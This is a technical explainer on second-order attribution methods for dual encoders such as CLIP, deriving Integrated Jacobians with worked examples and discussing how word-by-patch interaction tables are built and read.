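# Second-order attributions: which caption words match which image regions in dual encoders

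## Why one heatmap per image cannot show which words match which regions

A dual encoder is a neural network that turns two inputs into separate vectors and compares the vectors to score how well the inputs match. The most widely used one for pictures is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP takes an image and a caption and returns a single similarity score. Second-order attribution methods split that score into contributions from pairs of one word and one image region. Most tools for explaining CLIP are simpler and colour the image by how much each region affected the score, which gives one heatmap per image and caption. Such a heatmap can be entirely correct and still not show which word goes with which region, partly because of how CLIP computes its score and partly because of simple arithmetic.

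### From a caption and an image to one number

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP's text encoder splits the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds an end marker. It then processes this sequence with a transformer, a network whose layers mix information between positions. After the last layer, CLIP keeps only the vector at the end marker, and a linear projection turns it into the caption's embedding, a single vector that represents the whole caption.

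The versions of CLIP discussed here encode images with a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and adds one extra position, the class token. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP* that only the class token's final vector enters the score. A patch therefore affects the score only through the earlier attention layers that feed the class token.

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. With *a* for the image, *b* for the caption, *g* for the image encoder and *h* for the text encoder:

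$$s = \frac{g(a)\cdot h(b)}{\|g(a)\|\,\|h(b)\|}$$

*g(a)* depends only on the image, and *h(b)* only on the caption. The model combines them in just this one multiplication, and by then each is a single list of numbers in which no entry corresponds to the word "dog" or to the upper left corner.

Training does not separate individual words and regions either, because no label links a word to a region. Each step used a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, which makes about a billion possible pairings. The training objective raises the cosine similarity of the 32,768 true pairings and lowers that of all the others. Radford and colleagues first trained the model to predict the words of the caption, but it learned too slowly, so they switched to the easier task of predicting which text "as a whole" goes with which image. CLIP may still connect "dog" with the patches that show the dog as a by-product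 of training, but checking this requires a separate method.

Some matching models don't have this problem. ColBERT, a text search model described in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025), keeps one vector for every token. For each query token, it finds the best-matching token in the document, then adds up these best match scores. Its computation therefore includes a token-by-token table that anyone can print out, which CLIP's does not. Opitz and colleagues still urge caution in reading ColBERT's table, because each token's vector already contains some information from the surrounding text.

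### What a first-order attribution is

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature's contribution to the output relative to a baseline. This is a first-order attribution because it assigns values only to individual features, not to pairs. If the features are image patches, the list is a heatmap. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of information; for images, it is usually all black. Some baseline is hard to avoid, because attributing an outcome to a cause means comparing it with what would have happened without that cause.

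The obvious way to get such a list is to take the gradient, that is, to ask how much the output moves when a feature moves slightly. This can fail badly. Take a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is responsible for the entire rise. The method of Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients, instead collects the gradients along the straight line from the reference *x′* to the input *x*:

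$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the model's output, *i* indexes the features, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. In the one-variable example with reference 0, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the full rise in the output.

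That the numbers come out right is no accident. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the quantity they claim to explain:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along a line. If the reference's score is close to zero, the heatmap's values add up to approximately the input's score.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the reference is zero for both. Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to the first input, while the Shapley-Shubik method, from economics, credits half to each. Both attributions sum to 1, so both are complete. The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method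 of its kind with certain desirable properties. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, and they offer new characterizations. So it's safest to treat a complete heatmap as one defensible way of dividing the score.

### First-order maps are valid for CLIP

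*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), a study that uses CLIP to model where people look, states that integrated gradients is "not applicable to dual encoders". In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) had called it "not directly applicable" to Siamese encoders, which are dual encoders that use the same network for both inputs.

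First-order attribution works on a dual encoder if one input is held fixed. With the caption fixed, its embedding *h(b)* is a constant vector, so the score is an ordinary differentiable function of the image, which is all the completeness result requires. The patch values then add up to the score of this image with this caption, minus the score of the black image with this caption. Holding the image fixed instead gives a value for each word. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024, from the same Stuttgart group as the 2023 paper) notes that a first-order method can attribute the overall similarity to the image or to the caption, but cannot capture interactions between the two.

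Within that limit, the maps are useful. Grad-ECLIP, for example, uses the gradient of the score at the image encoder's last attention layer to weight what each patch passes to the class token. Zhao and colleagues tested it by deleting pixels from ImageNet pictures, starting with those the map scored highest, and measuring how accurately CLIP classified the object. Average accuracy over the deletion steps was 0.246 with Grad-ECLIP's ordering, against 0.285 for the best of the older methods they compared. Lower is better, because accuracy falls faster when the pixels CLIP depends on are deleted first.

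They also ran a small user study in which 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Their accuracy rose from 67.6% without heatmaps to 80.0% with them. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.032 corresponds to a one-sided test, and every participant did the images without heatmaps first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Still, a first-order map seems the right choice for someone who wants to know which parts of a picture raised the score of a given caption.

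For the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee", Grad-ECLIP highlights the dog and the frisbee in the image, and "dog" and "frisbee" in the caption. Neither heatmap shows which word CLIP matched to which region. A viewer naturally pairs "dog" with the dog and "frisbee" with the frisbee, but that pairing comes from the viewer's own knowledge of what dogs look like.

### Two words, two regions

A small invented example shows exactly what is missing. Let the caption have two words that matter, "dog" and "frisbee", and let the image have two regions, one for each object. Suppose the score is 0.30 and that it really does split into word-region contributions. In one model the contributions look like this:

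| | Dog region | Frisbee region | Sum for the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| "frisbee" | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sum for the region | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

In another model they look like this:

| | Dog region | Frisbee region | Sum for the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "frisbee" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Sum for the region | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

One model matches each word to its object, while the other matches each word to the wrong object. Yet both models have the same image heatmap (the bottom row) and the same word heatmap (the right-hand column). Looking at the two heatmaps together still doesn't show which words match which regions, because each one already summarizes the whole table and adds up to the full 0.30.

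Negative contributions disappear in the same way. If the two matching cells contain 0.40 and the two mismatched cells contain −0.25, every sum is again 0.15. In that model the frisbee region counts heavily against the word "dog", but no first-order map would show this.

The gap grows quickly with the number of patches and tokens. One common version of CLIP cuts an image into 196 patches. With a 30-token caption, there are 5,880 word-patch pairs, but the two heatmaps together contain only 226 numbers, one of them redundant because both maps have the same total. The heatmaps therefore leave out 5,655 degrees of freedom. This also matters in practice. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) measured how first-order maps fail as an image contains more objects.

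The embeddings may not reveal the pairing either. For example, suppose a simplified dual encoder where every word and every region adds its own two-number vector to its side's embedding, and the score is the plain dot product of the two embeddings, the sum of the products of matching entries. The dog region adds (0.387, 0) and the frisbee region adds (0, 0.387). The correct table results if the word "dog" adds (0.387, 0) and "frisbee" adds (0, 0.387), and the backwards table results if the two words swap vectors. In both cases, the image and caption embeddings are both (0.387, 0.387) and the score is 0.30. To recover the pairing, a method has to trace how each word and each region shaped its embedding inside the encoders.

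### Why not make a new heatmap for "dog"?

One way to see what "dog" matches is to give CLIP the caption "dog" alone and draw a heatmap for it. This works in the stripped-down model, where the heat falls on the dog region in the correct version and on the frisbee region in the backwards one. If CLIP only added up word vectors and did nothing else to the sum, there would be little need for second-order methods.

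CLIP does neither. Its text encoder mixes the tokens through many layers before producing an output at the end marker, so "dog" may contribute something quite different inside a sentence than it does alone. Dividing by vector length is also a problem, even in the stripped-down model. If that model uses the cosine instead of the dot product, the full caption scores 1, while "dog" and "frisbee" as separate captions score about 0.71 each. The separate heatmaps would then explain a total of about 1.41, which is more than the full caption's score.

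One-word captions are also unusual inputs for CLIP. Radford and colleagues report that images in their training data were rarely paired with a single word, and that a word on its own can be ambiguous, since "crane" can mean a bird or a machine and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. Wrapping a label in the phrase "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%. If a caption describes a boxer asleep on a sofa, the rest of the sentence makes the dog the likely meaning, but a heatmap computed for "boxer" alone doesn't use that context.

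In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a picture shows three toys, and the heatmap for "toy" covers all three. When a colour word is added, the heat concentrates on the toy of that colour. The text encoder may represent "toy" more narrowly after a colour word, or "toy" may still match all three toys while the colour word counts against two of them. Grad-ECLIP keeps only positive values, so its heatmaps would not show that negative effect, and the maps for the separate words can't distinguish between the two explanations.

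The best defence of the workaround comes from the same paper. For 60 images, Zhao and colleagues added the maps of two single words and compared the sum with the map of the two-word phrase. For phrases that fit the image, the cosine similarity was 0.975 for an adjective with a noun and 0.981 for a verb with a noun. Taking the maximum of the two maps at each point, instead of the sum, gave 0.962 and 0.974, so this measure hardly distinguishes adding from a rather different operation and is not strong evidence that word maps add up. Even a perfect sum would not show that each word's share is right, for the same reason that the column sums above fit opposite tables. Zhao and colleagues list linking each important word of a sentence to each important region as future work.

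A better variant is to delete "dog" from the full caption and subtract the new heatmap from the old one. The other words stay in place, so the difference gives some information about the role of "dog" in this sentence. But the differences for all the words generally don't add up to the original map, because deleting "playing" may also change what "dog" contributes.

### What a second-order explanation has to supply

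Showing which words match which regions requires a value for every word-patch pair, computed for the full caption and the full image together. These values can be summed into a heatmap for any word or group of words, but they cannot be recovered from a heatmap. Baniecki and colleagues prove for their own method that a pairwise explanation converts into a first-order one.

The values must also add up to a defined quantity, or it is unclear what a value of 0.15 in a cell is part of. With one input, that quantity is the score minus the score of the reference. With two inputs there are two references, a black image and an empty caption, and a dual encoder may give some images a fairly high score whatever the caption is. That part of the score belongs to no word-patch pair. It can be left out of the table, spread over the cells or reported separately, but the method's description must specify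 which, because the choice affects the values in the table.

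## The derivation, first worked out for pairs of sentences

Two methods from 2020 assigned values to pairs of features. Integrated Hessians measures interactions within a single input, while BiLRP explains the similarity a network computes between two inputs. In 2023, Möller and colleagues published Integrated Jacobians for sentence encoders. It integrates along a path, as Integrated Hessians does, and treats the two inputs separately, as BiLRP does.

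### Interactions within one input

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the fact that the value integrated gradients gives to feature *i* is itself a differentiable function of the input. One can therefore apply integrated gradients a second time and ask how much of the credit for feature *i* is due to feature *j*. They call the result Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. For two different features it is

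$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

Each feature also gets its own term, Γ*ᵢᵢ*, and all the values add up to *F(x) − F(x′)*, as in integrated gradients.

In one of their examples, a network's output is high if exactly one of two features is on, and low if both are off or both are on. Integrated gradients gives identical attributions to the two low cases. Integrated Hessians distinguishes them because it gives a negative interaction when both features are on. Each feature alone would raise the output, but together they cancel out. Second derivatives taken only at the input would not show this interaction, since the output is flat there.

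Joining two sentences into one long input and applying Integrated Hessians to their similarity score would put much of the score outside the word pairs. A simple example is a score that is the product of two numbers, with a baseline of zero. Neither number contributes anything without the other, so one would expect the whole output to go to the pair. Integrated Hessians gives the pair only half of it (a quarter for each order of the two numbers). The other half goes to main effects, the parts of a score that a method assigns to single features.

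### Relevance through both branches

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, begin with an encoder so simple that the pairs appear by themselves. If the encoder only multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, the similarity of *x* and *x′* is

$$\langle Wx, Wx'\rangle = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_{:,i},\, W_{:,i'}\rangle\; x_i\,x'_{i'}$$

where *W*₍:,ᵢ₎ is the column of *W* for feature *i*. Each pair of features has its own term, and the terms add up to the score.

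Deep networks aren't linear, so Eberle and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This technique starts from a network's output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it. BiLRP does this separately for every entry *m* of the embedding φ, once for each input, and combines the results:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x') = \sum_m \mathrm{LRP}(\varphi_m, x)\otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\varphi_m, x')$$

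The symbol ⊗ stands for the table of products of each number in the first list with each number in the second. Replacing LRP with the gradient times the input in the same formula gives a simpler method called Hessian × Product.

To test both methods, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, a task in which the correct pairs are known. Hessian × Product found the matches but added some spurious negative values. BiLRP greatly reduced these when a parameter was set to a suitable small, nonzero value. Eberle and colleagues could tell which value worked best because they knew the correct pairs, which nobody knows for a real similarity model.

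BiLRP also gave some surprising results on photographs. In one pair, an image network matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In another, the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of the first picture rather than the large animals a viewer would expect to match.

BiLRP also works on text. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, fine-tuned a model on a noun-matching task with known word pairs. BiLRP's tables had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true pairs, against 0.62 for Hessian × Product and 0.67 for a direct comparison of token embeddings. They didn't test Integrated Jacobians, so these figures don't show whether it is better or worse than BiLRP.

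Eberle and colleagues prove that BiLRP's values add up to the score for networks that use only rectifier units (which replace negative numbers with zero) and have no bias terms. Transformers don't meet these conditions. The completeness result for integrated Jacobians requires only that the encoders be differentiable.

### From four scores to one table

Let the score be the dot product *f(a, b) = g(a) · h(b)*, with reference inputs *r_a* and *r_b*. The derivation of Möller and colleagues begins with four scores:

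$$\Delta = f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

Suppose the four scores are 0.80, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, in that order. With *b* as the partner, replacing the reference *r_a* with *a* raises the score from 0.10 to 0.80, a gain of 0.70. With the empty partner *r_b*, the same replacement raises it from 0.05 to 0.15, a gain of 0.10. The difference between the two gains, 0.60, depends on *a* and *b* being together. This difference is Δ, the quantity that the pairwise table divides. Anything that *a* or *b* contributes regardless of its partner cancels out.

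The next step turns Δ into an integral. The difference *f(a, y) − f(r_a, y)* is a function of *y*, and Δ is its change as *y* moves from *r_b* to *b*. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this change equals the integral of the derivative with respect to *y*. Doing the same for the first input gives

$$\Delta = \sum_{i,j}\int_{r_b}^{b}\!\int_{r_a}^{a} \frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,dx_i\,dy_j$$

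So far, this would work for any differentiable model with two inputs. The special structure of a dual encoder comes in now. Its score is a sum over the embedding entries *k*, and in each term *g* depends only on *x* and *h* only on *y*:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j} = \sum_k \frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial h_k(y)}{\partial y_j}$$

The double integral therefore splits into products of two single integrals, which saves a great deal of computation. With *N* points on each path, a model that mixed its inputs would have to be evaluated at *N*² combinations of points, while a dual encoder only has to be evaluated at *N* points for each input. The split also means that Integrated Jacobians only needs the first derivatives of each encoder. Janizek and colleagues needed second derivatives, which are zero in a network of rectifier units, so they had to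 replace those units with a smooth approximation.

What remains is to choose the paths. As in integrated gradients, they are straight lines, so *x*(α) = *r_a* + α(*a* − *r_a*), and the distance between input and reference moves outside the integral. Inside it is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every embedding entry with respect to every input feature. Averaging it along the path gives the integrated Jacobian:

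$$(J_a)_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*J_b* is the same for *h*, along the path from *r_b* to *b*. The attribution matrix is then

$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i\,\big(J_a^{\top}J_b\big)_{ij}\,(b - r_b)_j, \qquad \sum_{i,j}A_{ij} = \Delta$$

Möller and colleagues worked this out for one encoder that processes both inputs. But no step depends on the encoder being shared, so *g* can encode images and *h* captions, as in Moeller and colleagues' version for CLIP.

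There is a simpler way to read the formula. For a fixed embedding entry *k*, the product (*a − r_a*)ᵢ(*J_a*)ₖᵢ is just the integrated-gradients value of feature *i* for that entry. So one can run ordinary integrated gradients on every entry of both embeddings, multiply the two lists for each entry and add up the tables:

$$A = \sum_k \mathrm{IG}(g_k)\otimes \mathrm{IG}(h_k)$$

This is the BiLRP formula with integrated gradients in place of LRP. It also makes completeness easy to check. The values for entry *k* of the first embedding add up to *gₖ(a) − gₖ(r_a)*, and those for the second add up to *hₖ(b) − hₖ(r_b)*. Multiplying these differences and summing over *k* gives the four terms of Δ.

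In a transformer, each token enters as a vector, often with hundreds of entries, so the full matrix is far too large to read. Because the values are additive, we can sum all the matrix entries for one token of the first sentence and one token of the second to get a single number for that pair, without changing the total.

### A case small enough to check by hand

Let *g(a)* = (*a*₁, *a*₁*a*₂) and *h(b)* = *b*, with *a* = (1, 2), *b* = (3, 1) and both references at zero. The embeddings are (1, 2) and (3, 1), so the score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The references have zero embeddings, so the other three terms of Δ are zero and the table should add up to 5.

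The path for *a* runs through the points (α, 2α). The first embedding entry is just *a*₁, so its derivatives are 1 and 0 everywhere. The second is a product, so its derivative with respect to each feature is the other feature, which gives 2α and α. Their averages along the path are 1 and ½:

$$J_a = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & \tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_b = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

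Multiplying *J_a*ᵀ*J_b* row by row with *a* and column by column with *b* produces the attribution matrix:

| | *b*₁ = 3 | *b*₂ = 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ = 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| *a*₂ = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The score has two terms, *a*₁*b*₁ = 3 and *a*₁*a*₂*b*₂ = 2. The 3 goes to the pair *a*₁ and *b*₁. No term contains both *a*₂ and *b*₁, so their cell is zero. The 2 depends on three features, but a table of pairs has no cell for a triple, so Integrated Jacobians divides it equally between *a*₁ with *b*₂ and *a*₂ with *b*₂. A similar but less neat split occurs when two words of one sentence jointly match a word of the other.

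Using only the gradient at the endpoint, α = 1, gives a different table:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 2\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

Hessian × Product gives a sum of 7 because it counts the product *a*₁*a*₂ twice, once in the derivative for *a*₁ and once in the derivative for *a*₂. It gives the right total if doubling an input always doubles its embedding, but here doubling *a* quadruples the second entry of its embedding. Integrating over the whole path corrects the error.

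The row sums, 4 and 1, are exactly what ordinary integrated gradients gives for *a* when *b* is held fixed.

As with first-order attributions, completeness fixes only the total. Assigning the whole 2 to *a*₁ and *b*₂ would also give a table that adds up to 5. Möller and colleagues call their attributions "provably correct", but that doesn't determine how to divide a three-way term. In their 2025 survey, Opitz and colleagues, including Möller, are more careful and advise against treating any such method's output as the one true explanation of a score.

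### Making the total equal the score

A user normally wants to explain the score, not a combination of four scores. Δ equals the score only if the three terms with a reference are zero, which isn't automatic. Möller and colleagues use a sequence of padding tokens (tokens that fill unused positions and carry no content) as the reference. A sentence encoder doesn't map this sequence to a zero vector, and it is hard to find an input that it does map to one.

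So they move the origin instead. They replace the original encoder *e′* with *e(c) = e′(c) − e′(r)*, which gives the reference *r* an embedding of exactly zero, so every dot product with it is also zero. The adjusted model uses the plain dot product because cosine similarity divides by the length of each embedding, and the reference's embedding has length zero.

These changes alter the score. Writing *x* and *y* for two original embeddings and *c* for that of the reference,

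$$(x-c)\cdot(y-c) = x\cdot y - x\cdot c - c\cdot y + c\cdot c$$

The right-hand side has the same four terms as Δ. The shift therefore makes the four-term difference the model's new score, and fine-tuning then has to make it a good measure of similarity. Möller and colleagues fine-tuned several models on a benchmark of sentence pairs labeled for similarity. They measured the rank correlation between the labels and the models' scores, multiplied here by 100. The first two models in the table had already learned to compare sentences, while the other three had only had general language training.

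| Base model | Standard, cosine | Adjusted, cosine | Adjusted, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| S-distillRoBERTa | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| MPNet | 86.3 | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| distillRoBERTa | 84.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

Möller and colleagues report that adjusting the best model, S-MPNet, lowers its score by 1.7 points, from 87.6 to 85.9, and they call the drop modest. But both figures use the cosine, while the attributions add up to the dot product. With the dot product, the adjusted model reaches only 82.6, which is 5.0 points below the standard model. Dividing every cell by the product of the two embedding lengths would make the table add up to the cosine without changing its pattern, but it would not explain how each word affects those lengths.

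A second drawback is that the exact table describes the adjusted model, so someone who wants to know why a search engine's existing encoder rated two texts as similar would get an explanation of a different, newly trained encoder.

### How many steps, and at which layer

A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so it averages the Jacobian over *N* equally spaced points on the path. Because of completeness, the difference between the table's total and the model's score measures the resulting error. Individual cells can still be inaccurate when this difference is small, because errors in different cells can cancel out.

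The number of steps needed depends heavily on the layer. The method can take the vectors at a later layer as its features, instead of the input tokens, and treat the rest of the network as the function to explain. In S-MPNet, 50 steps were enough at layer nine for an error of about 0.005. Layer seven took 1,000 steps to reach about 0.002. For the earlier layers, the error had not begun to converge even at 2,500 steps, the most that Möller and colleagues could run. A RoBERTa model of the same depth did much better, with an error of about 0.01 even at the input. So the difficulty depends on the model as well as on how many layers lie between the features and the score.

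Each point also takes a lot of computation. According to Opitz and colleagues, building the two Jacobians takes one backward pass through the network for every embedding entry of each input. With embeddings of 768 numbers, a common size, and 50 points on each path, one pair of sentences needs 76,800 backward passes, although many can run in parallel.

Near the output, as in ColBERT's table, each token's vector also reflects the words around it, so a high value for "coffee" at layer nine can't be attributed to that word alone. Möller and colleagues had to accept this limitation for S-MPNet because the calculation didn't converge at the layers where the words are still separate.

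### What the sentence tables contain

In one example, the adjusted S-MPNet gives two sentences about coffee a score of 0.82. The layer-nine table links "coffee" in one sentence with "coffee" in the other, and "not … good" with "bad".

Across 1,000 test pairs, 38% of the values at layer eleven are negative. Möller and colleagues conclude that the model can balance matches against mismatches, and they show a pair in which "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence and lowers its score. If one computes the table from the output vectors instead, 95% of the values are positive and the negative contribution of "poorly" disappears. The choice of layer can therefore affect whether a table shows any mismatch. Whether a negative value reliably indicates a mismatch is a separate question, which the image experiments can test better.

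The scores are also spread over more token pairs than a quick look at a table suggests. The strongest 5% of token pairs, ranked by size regardless of sign, add up to 77% of the score on average. But the standard deviation is 133 percentage points, so for many sentence pairs the strongest cells add up to far more than the score, far less, or even a negative number. Bringing the standard deviation below 5% requires including at least 78% of all token pairs, which is a good reason not to trim a table to its strongest cells. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), for example, which applies BiLRP to pairs of images, does something similar in its drawings by omitting values close to zero, even though a large table has many of them.

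Möller and colleagues averaged the token values into word values, labelled each word's part of speech and looked at the highest-ranking pairs. They found that the models rely mainly on nouns and verbs. This was a pilot study, and the share of nouns and verbs among the top pairs also depends on how often they occur in the sentences. The evidence for nouns is stronger because a study using a different method supports it. In that earlier study, described by Opitz and colleagues, Nikolaev and Padó built sentences with controlled vocabulary and grammar and measured what determined their similarity. Sharing the same noun participants mattered more than sharing the same predicate, which suggests that nouns and verbs are not equally important.

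### Explaining a model without retraining it

The main limitation of the 2023 method was that it required fine-tuning, since most people want to explain a model that already exists. *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (2024), a follow-up by Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, introduced an approximate version that does not adjust the model. Without those adjustments, the table is no longer guaranteed to add up to the score.

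The derivation itself survives intact. For any differentiable dual encoder, including one that uses cosine similarity, the table still adds up to Δ. What no longer holds is that Δ equals the score, and the difference can be large. In the worked example, move the first reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and leave everything else as it was. The reference now scores 3 with *b*, and the table becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

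It adds up to 2, although the score is still 5. The feature *a*₁ has the same value in the input as in the reference, so it gets no credit, even though the score would be zero without it.

In a Siamese encoder that uses the cosine, two reference sequences made of the same number of padding tokens are the same input, so their cosine with each other is 1. Suppose two sentences score 0.80 and each scores 0.10 with the reference. Then Δ is 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 1 = 1.60, twice the score, so a cell can't be read as a share of 0.80. Checking for this discrepancy takes only three more scores. With separate encoders for images and text, the two references are different inputs with different embeddings, so their score need not be close to 1.

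Opitz and colleagues report that the approximate attributions correlate "sufficiently" with the exact ones, but they give no figure, and Möller worked on both the method and the survey. Correlation is also a fairly weak test here. It doesn't change if the same amount is added to every cell of a table, so two tables can correlate perfectly and still differ in which values are negative. The reported correlation is therefore better evidence that the two versions have the same strongest pairs than that they have the same signs.

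For sentences, negative values would be most useful for showing that a model has noticed a negation. The examples with "poorly" and "not … good" look encouraging, but a negative cell for "poorly" in one sentence pair is not enough to show that a model handles negation in general. Opitz and colleagues count the 2024 attribution work among several independent findings that text similarity models don't take enough account of negation. In another of these findings, Weller and colleagues asked retrieval models to rank documents that differed only in a negation, and most of the models did no better than random ranking.

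## Word-by-patch attributions in CLIP

Moeller and colleagues, whose final paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, apply Integrated Jacobians to CLIP without retraining it or shifting its origin. They therefore use the approximate version of the method, in which the table adds up to the four-score difference Δ, which may not equal the score. The derivation carries over unchanged, but a user still has to choose the references, the number of integration steps and the layer whose vectors serve as features.

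### Building the table

The references are a black image and a sequence of padding tokens. Moeller and colleagues use 50 steps for each integral and, in most experiments, take the vectors at the second-to-last hidden layer of each encoder as features. The black image and the photograph therefore pass through the lower layers first, and the straight path connects their hidden vectors rather than their pixels.

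The layer can't be much later than this. Only the class token's final vector enters the score, so at the output of the last layer every patch would have a derivative of zero and the map would be blank. At least one attention layer must follow the chosen layer so that the class token can still draw information from the patches. A much earlier layer would require much more computation. The sentence models needed far more steps at early layers, and Moeller and colleagues describe attribution to the inputs themselves as possible but very computationally intensive.

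ViT-B/16, the version of CLIP that they study most, divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. At the hidden layer, each patch has 768 numbers and each token has 512. For a caption of 10 tokens, a table of all feature pairs would have about 771 million cells. Adding up the cells for each patch-token pair, as in the sentence tables, reduces this to 1,960 numbers.

The huge table never has to exist, because the summing can come first. For each of the 512 entries of the image embedding, integrated gradients gives a value to every feature. Adding these values over the 768 features of patch *p* gives one number per embedding entry, which makes a vector *u*ₚ of 512 numbers. The same steps on the text side give a vector *v*ₜ for token *t*. A cell of the table is then

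$$A_{pt} = u_p\cdot v_t, \qquad \sum_p u_p = g(a)-g(r_a), \qquad \sum_t v_t = h(b)-h(r_b)$$

where the sums run over every position at the chosen layer. The vector *u*ₚ is the patch's share of the change in the image embedding from black image to photograph, and *v*ₜ is the token's share of the corresponding change in the caption embedding. In the stripped-down dual encoder, where regions and words simply add their own vectors, the shares are exactly those vectors. Integrated Jacobians produces a comparable split for an encoder that doesn't just add.

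A patch's share doesn't depend on the caption, so comparing one photograph with a thousand captions requires computing the image side only once. Each caption then needs only its own token vectors and a small matrix product.

The software uses hooks, which are functions that the machine learning library PyTorch runs whenever a network reaches a chosen layer. At the second-to-last layer, the hook replaces the hidden vectors with 50 mixtures of the input's vectors and the reference's. The rest of the network processes these as one batch, and backpropagation computes the derivatives. Users don't have to edit the model's code, and supporting a new architecture requires only one new hook. The package, available on PyPI as *exCLIP*, wraps a loaded CLIP model and returns the interactions between all tokens and patches in a single call. It also works with OpenCLIP, a family of open reimplementations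 of CLIP.

Fifty steps leave a small numerical error. Moeller and colleagues average the derivatives at the points 1/50, 2/50 and so on up to 1. In the worked example, where the table should add up to 5, this rule gives 5.04, while a single step gives 7. They also show that a single step with references of zero turns their method into Interaction-CAM, an older gradient-based technique. For CLIP, the error is the difference between the table's total and Δ, not between the total and the score.

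They also describe the number of steps as the method's only hyperparameter, but the references and the layer are choices too, and taking more steps doesn't make the table less dependent on them.

### Reading the table by phrase or by box

A table of 1,960 numbers is too large to read entry by entry, so one selects part of it and sums the entries. The example caption on PyPI describes a white husky and a black dog running in a snowy forest. Suppose Integrated Jacobians gives the following invented values for this caption, each already a sum over several tokens and many patches.

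| | Husky box | Black dog box | Rest of image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "white husky" | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| "black dog" | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| All other words | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Selecting the phrase "white husky" means adding the table's rows for its tokens, which gives one number for each of the 196 patches. These numbers can be drawn over the photograph as a heatmap, with positive values in red and negative values in blue. Here the husky would be red and the black dog blue. Selecting the husky's box means adding the columns for the patches inside it, which gives one number per token. These numbers can be used to color the caption in the same way, with "white husky" in red and "black dog" in pale blue.

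Both maps come from the same table, so they include the same value, 0.06, for the pair "white husky" and the husky's box.

Adding up the attributions of a phrase's tokens can also hide negative contributions. If "white" contributes 0.08 to the husky's box and "husky" contributes −0.02, the phrase map shows only 0.06. When a phrase's map looks weak, its tokens may have cancelled out, so it helps to check them individually.

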